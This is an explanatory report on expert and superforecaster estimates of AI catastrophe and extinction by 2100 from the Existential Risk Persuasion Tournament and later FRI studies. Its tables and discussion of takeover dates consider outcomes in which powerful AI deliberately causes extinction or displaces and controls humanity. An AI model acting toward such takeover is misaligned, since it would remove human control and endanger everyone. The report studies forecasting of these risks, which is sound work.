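At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider range of outcomes. "Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thought.

| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Humans deliberately use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Powerful AI deliberately causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
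| Powerful AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 0.01% | 3% |
| Population falls below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Human misuse of AI makes life very bad, without extinction or a halved population | 4% | 2% |
| AI makes life very bad without human direction, extinction or a halved population | 2.5% | 1% |

The sceptics thought a disaster that at least halved the population but left survivors was more than 15 times as likely as all three kinds of extinction together, while the concerned group thought it was only a third as likely. Adding up the medians gives a chance of avoiding extinction in a disaster that at least halves the population of about 94% for sceptics and 24% for the concerned group. Survivors who rebuild, stay poor or live under AI control all count as the same outcome in the question.

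The study gives dates for takeover rather than group probabilities. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, which suggests about an even chance by then. The same group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, so its medians imply at least a 30% chance that AI would displace humans without causing extinction or permanent collapse. Among the 11 sceptics, three answered "never" instead of giving a date.

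The groups' forecasts came much closer together over a thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that at least one of the six outcomes in the table would happen by 3023. They expected the trouble at very different times. The concerned group put 35% before 2100 and 3% in the following century. The sceptics put 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% after that. (The sceptics' three figures add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because they are separate medians.)

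This apparent agreement does not extend to recovery. A population that halved and then grew back would count in full, as would a surveillance state in which nobody died. Rosenberg and colleagues examined the sceptics' reasoning and interviewed some of them. They found that a major collapse followed by recovery, after which people either control AI or do not develop it, was one of the futures sceptics tended to consider more likely. This is the clearest sign that some forecasters expected survivors to rebuild, but FRI did not ask them for a probability.

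### Why the follow-up groups cannot stand in for the XPT's

FRI chose these participants because they disagreed, so the gap between their forecasts is weak evidence about forecasters in general. If everyone in one group gives a forecast below 1% and everyone in the other gives one above 10%, the group medians must be more than nine percentage points apart, even if almost everyone outside the study would have said 3%.

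The sceptics gave 0.12% for extinction or permanent collapse, while the XPT's superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction alone, even though adding permanent collapse to the question should raise a forecast. The most likely explanation is that FRI had left out the more worried superforecasters. The concerned group was also not a sample of the XPT's AI experts, whose median for extinction was 3%. Its members were recruited through recommendations, and they made their forecasts after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

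Selection probably also exaggerates the disagreement about recovery. A forecast of existential catastrophe depends on how likely the forecaster thinks a huge disaster is and how likely they think it is to be permanent. People with extremely low forecasts will tend to give lower values for both than people with high forecasts. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts may therefore have been much closer on whether survivors would recover than the follow-up's 88% and 37% suggest.

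## How much weight each group's forecasts deserve

A forecaster can be right about how likely an AI catastrophe is and wrong about how many people would survive it. Evidence that one group is more reliable may therefore support its catastrophe forecast, its implied extinction share, both, or neither. Most of the evidence from the XPT concerns the catastrophe forecast.

### The best predictors of other people's answers

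Nobody can check the forecasts for 2100 yet, but FRI could check how well participants predicted one another's forecasts, the skill reciprocal scoring rewards. Hadshar gives separate medians for the top fifth of scorers in each group (16 superforecasters and five AI experts).

| Top fifth of | By | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio | Ratio in the full group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 10 | 100 |
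| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.46% | 0.002% | 230 | 24 |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 1.82% | 0.088% | 21 | 5.6 |
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 100 | 17.5 |
| AI experts | 2050 | 0.5% | 0.08% | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| AI experts | 2100 | 3% | 0.24% | 12.5 | 4 |

For 2100, the top superforecasters' median for catastrophe was 15% lower than that of superforecasters overall, but their median for extinction was 77% lower. They thought a catastrophe was much less likely to kill nearly everyone than the full group did. The top experts gave lower forecasts than experts overall for both outcomes, and their catastrophe forecast was a quarter of the full expert group's.

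The forecasts of the two groups' top scorers were also closer together. The top-scoring experts' extinction forecast was 2.7 times that of the top-scoring superforecasters, compared with 7.9 times for the full groups. Anyone who trusted the top scorers would sharply lower the experts' catastrophe forecast and conclude that an AI catastrophe would have a more than 90% chance of not causing extinction.

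People with high reciprocal scores may deserve trust because they also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, and because predicting what informed opponents will say takes some understanding of their arguments. But Hadshar notes that nobody knows whether they are also accurate when forecasting decades ahead.

FRI cautions that the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' views. The two groups predicted the experts' views about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other at length, so their scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views rather than good judgment about the future.

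The score may also favour people with low forecasts. Suppose that everyone assumes others think roughly as they do, and that the score counts errors in percentage points. A forecaster who guesses 0% for the superforecasters' catastrophe median misses by about two points, while one who guesses 30% misses by 28, whatever the true risk is. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, which fits this pattern but doesn't show that they misjudged the risk itself.

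A high score is even weaker evidence about whether humanity would survive an AI catastrophe. Someone who perfectly predicted the superforecasters' medians for catastrophe and extinction would have predicted a ratio of 5.6 between them, but the top superforecasters' own medians have a ratio of 21. They seem to have disagreed on this point with the group whose forecasts they predicted well. They may have had good reasons, but the score did not measure how good those reasons were.

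Both groups are also small. The median of the five experts' answers is the third-highest answer. If the experts were a random sample, the range from their lowest answer to their highest would have only a 94% chance of containing the true median. For the 16 superforecasters, a 95% interval would run from the fourth answer to the 13th. Their ratio goes from 10 to 230 and back to 21 as the deadline moves, which looks more like noise than a considered view about survivors.

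### Who agreed to take part

Many of the experts had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 42% of experts (in all fields, not only AI) and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup.

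In the extreme case where every expert who had attended a meetup gave a higher forecast than every expert who had not, the median for all experts would be at the 86th percentile of those who had not attended (50/58). Under the same assumption, the superforecasters' median would be at the 55th percentile (50/91). The real effect must be smaller, but attendance could have shifted the experts' median much more than the superforecasters'.

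People who have studied a danger closely may seek out others who worry about it, so attending a meetup does not make someone's forecast wrong. The experts also did not just repeat the movement's best-known estimates. Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over the next century, so one reader expected a group with so many attendees to give a low nuclear forecast. The nuclear experts' median was 0.55% for extinction alone.

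Other kinds of selection may have worked in the opposite direction. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger recalled three superforecasters who declined to join because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks were not serious. The superforecasters who took part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing a risk than forecasting it. Karger was less concerned about this because the experts' answers resembled those in earlier surveys, but those surveys also depended on who was willing to answer.

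About 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, which suggests that the tournament suited superforecasters better. A reader of the announcement argued that joining a long forecasting contest is more unusual for a scientist than for a superforecaster, so the experts who joined were probably unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. This explanation is a guess without more data, which the reader proposed collecting by giving participants personality tests and recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison.

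Drop-out can also change a median even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 experts start, half with forecasts above 6% and half below. If 20 from the upper half and ten from the lower half leave, only ten of the remaining 30 are above 6%, so the median falls. The AI experts' extinction median fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament. Comparing the first forecasts of those who left with those of the experts who stayed would show whether drop-out contributed.

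We can't infer much about the extinction share from any of this. Having too many worried people in a sample will raise its catastrophe forecast, but those people need not think a catastrophe would be especially deadly. Some people join the movement because extinction would be so bad, not because they think it is the most likely kind of disaster.

### Complaints about effort

Some participants were unimpressed by their teammates. One, who believed that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, recalled that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Another member of that team thought existential catastrophe was impossible unless God decided to end the world. A participant who commented on FRI's announcement spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, found other people's notes hasty and hard to read, and gradually lost motivation.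 Others had better experiences, and one thought the best discussions came in the later stages.

Karger answered, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, that this criticism can be made of any study that relies on busy people, and that the XPT got more engagement from its participants than earlier studies of these risks did. The extra hours in FRI's 2023 follow-up also didn't bring its two sides much closer.

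Medians give some protection against careless answers. If nine of the 88 superforecasters had carelessly entered a number near zero for catastrophe, the median would still be at about the 45th percentile of the other 79 forecasts. The ratio of the extinction median to the catastrophe median has less protection, because carelessness may affect only one of the two. If those nine had thought carefully about catastrophe but entered a number near zero for extinction without much thought, the catastrophe median would not change and the ratio would fall.

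Medians also limit the influence of the forecasters most concerned about AI risk, whose long-range forecasts were particularly extreme. If an expert had answered 30% for catastrophe instead of 90%, the group's median would still have been 12%.

### Accuracy on questions with known outcomes

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a study of the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by the middle of that year. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The institute reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

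The typical participant was no more accurate than two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Rules like these would also predict that AI will never cause a catastrophe, and they would have a perfect record until the first catastrophe occurred.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

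| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. They are not independent, because one unexpected jump in AI's abilities could have produced all four. If we count them as a single result of typical size, the factor is about 2.8. Someone who began evenly split between the two groups' views of AI progress should therefore give the experts' view a probability between 74% and 98%.

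The experts' advantage may come from a general expectation that technology advances quickly. On climate technology, where progress was slow, they did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

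The study also tested whether more accurate participants gave higher or lower forecasts of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Karger had predicted a muddled result a year earlier. FRI had already compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and their median short-run forecasts hardly differed. Superforecasters, for instance, expected the largest AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while experts expected $65 million, and Karger thought both were too low. But experts who disagreed about such costs did not disagree much about risk. Karger compared the problem to standing at the start of a curve that could stay flat or rise exponentially. The early points look the same either way, so predicting them correctly does not show who understands how the curve will continue.

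### Why faster progress says little about survival

If neither disaster can happen without sufficiently powerful AI, a change in the chance that such AI arrives scales both forecasts by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose a forecaster raises that chance from 50% to 90% after seeing the benchmark results. Her forecasts of 2% for catastrophe and 0.35% for extinction would rise to 3.6% and 0.63%, but extinction would still make up 17.5% of the catastrophe risk.

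Underestimating AI progress can explain much of the superforecasters' low catastrophe forecast for 2050, but not their low forecast for 2100. Their median chance that AGI would exist was 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. If they thought catastrophe required AGI and became certain that AGI would exist by each date, with no other change in their views, their catastrophe forecast for 2050 would rise from 0.73% to about 3.6%, not far below the experts' 5%. Their forecast for 2100 would rise only from 2.13% to 2.8%, less than a quarter of the experts' 12%.

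The calculation leaves out the possibility that faster AI progress is itself dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists on its 2026 panel agreed, in their written reasons, that it raises risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

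If AGI is the only kind of AI that could kill everyone, faster progress could still raise the extinction share for a near date. The superforecasters' share for 2050 might then rise from 4% towards the 18% they implied for 2100, even if they still thought AGI would be just as deadly.

Whether people would survive a global catastrophe depends on famine, disease, weapons and the isolation of remote communities. An AI researcher who correctly predicted an AI system's mathematics score has no obvious advantage on those subjects, and neither does a superforecaster who is good at predicting elections. The questions with known outcomes covered renewable energy, carbon capture, biological and nuclear weapons, and AI, but they did not test forecasters' judgment about what happens after such a catastrophe.

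### Decisions that do not depend on choosing a group

Karger advised against choosing a midpoint between the groups' forecasts, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. There is very little research on how well people forecast events with tiny probabilities, and such forecasts are hard to test. The chance that none of 100 independent events happens is 37% if each has a 1% chance of happening, and 90% if each has a 0.1% chance. If none of them happened, that would therefore be only modest evidence that 0.1% was the better forecast.

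Karger suggested testing a decision with both groups' forecasts. The superforecasters' medians imply a 1.75% chance of an AI catastrophe with survivors by 2100, and the AI experts' medians imply a 9% chance. A plan to feed survivors that is worthwhile whenever this chance is above 1% is justified by either group's figures. A more expensive plan that needs a 5% chance is justified only by the experts' figures, so anyone considering it should treat its value as uncertain.

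Superforecasters and experts agreed on some decisions. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share. The exception was a question that asked participants to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters answered that question by putting nuclear weapons first and AI second. They may have thought that nuclear weapons deserved more money in total but that AI was more neglected.

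### Newer forecasts

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked experts or superforecasters again for both of the XPT's AI forecasts, catastrophe and extinction. The closest is FRI's survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026, but FRI has not published an extinction forecast from it, so it gives no new ratio.

The panel does provide a check on the catastrophe forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' forecast of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The XPT's AI experts had given 0.35% and 5%. For 2050, the XPT experts' forecast was 2.5 times the panel's, and the panel's was 2.7 times the superforecasters' 0.73%, so the panel falls almost exactly between the two groups in relative terms. AI progress had beaten expectations in the meantime, which should have raised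 forecasts. The panel's lower figure for 2050 therefore suggests that the XPT had recruited unusually worried experts, although the two groups of experts may differ in other ways.

Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about much smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance and the median expert 62%. The superforecasters' low forecasts in the XPT may therefore reflect doubt that the harm would reach a tenth of humanity, rather than a belief that AI was harmless.

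Other recent estimates use only one of the thresholds, or neither:

- *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in a version updated in 2026, reports that Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. It gives no matching forecast for catastrophe. Dividing the 3% by the site's 3.99% for an AI catastrophe in 2023 would mix opinions from different years.
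- MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practices continue. That harm could be a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or the collapse of democratic norms, so it could fall far short of a catastrophe in the XPT's sense.

*The Economics of p(doom)* also repeats a warning that Metaculus forecasters can safely predict survival, because their points will be worthless if everyone is dead. This gives them a reason to lower their extinction forecasts but much less reason to lower their catastrophe forecasts. In any future pair of these forecasts, that incentive would make catastrophes look more survivable than the forecasters believe.

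AI models may produce the next pair of catastrophe and extinction forecasts. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes a dashboard of weekly forecasts of catastrophic risks by several leading models. The models come close to superforecasters' accuracy on FRI's tests, and fatigue doesn't limit how many different death tolls they can forecast. But a model exposed to the XPT's results, in training or through a web search, would not be an independent check on them.

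FRI could also get a better answer from people by adding a question about extinction from AI to its panel. For the 2026 survey, it divided each respondent's forecast of AI catastrophe by their forecast of catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. With the added question, the same method would show how likely each respondent thinks an AI catastrophe would be to leave almost nobody alive.
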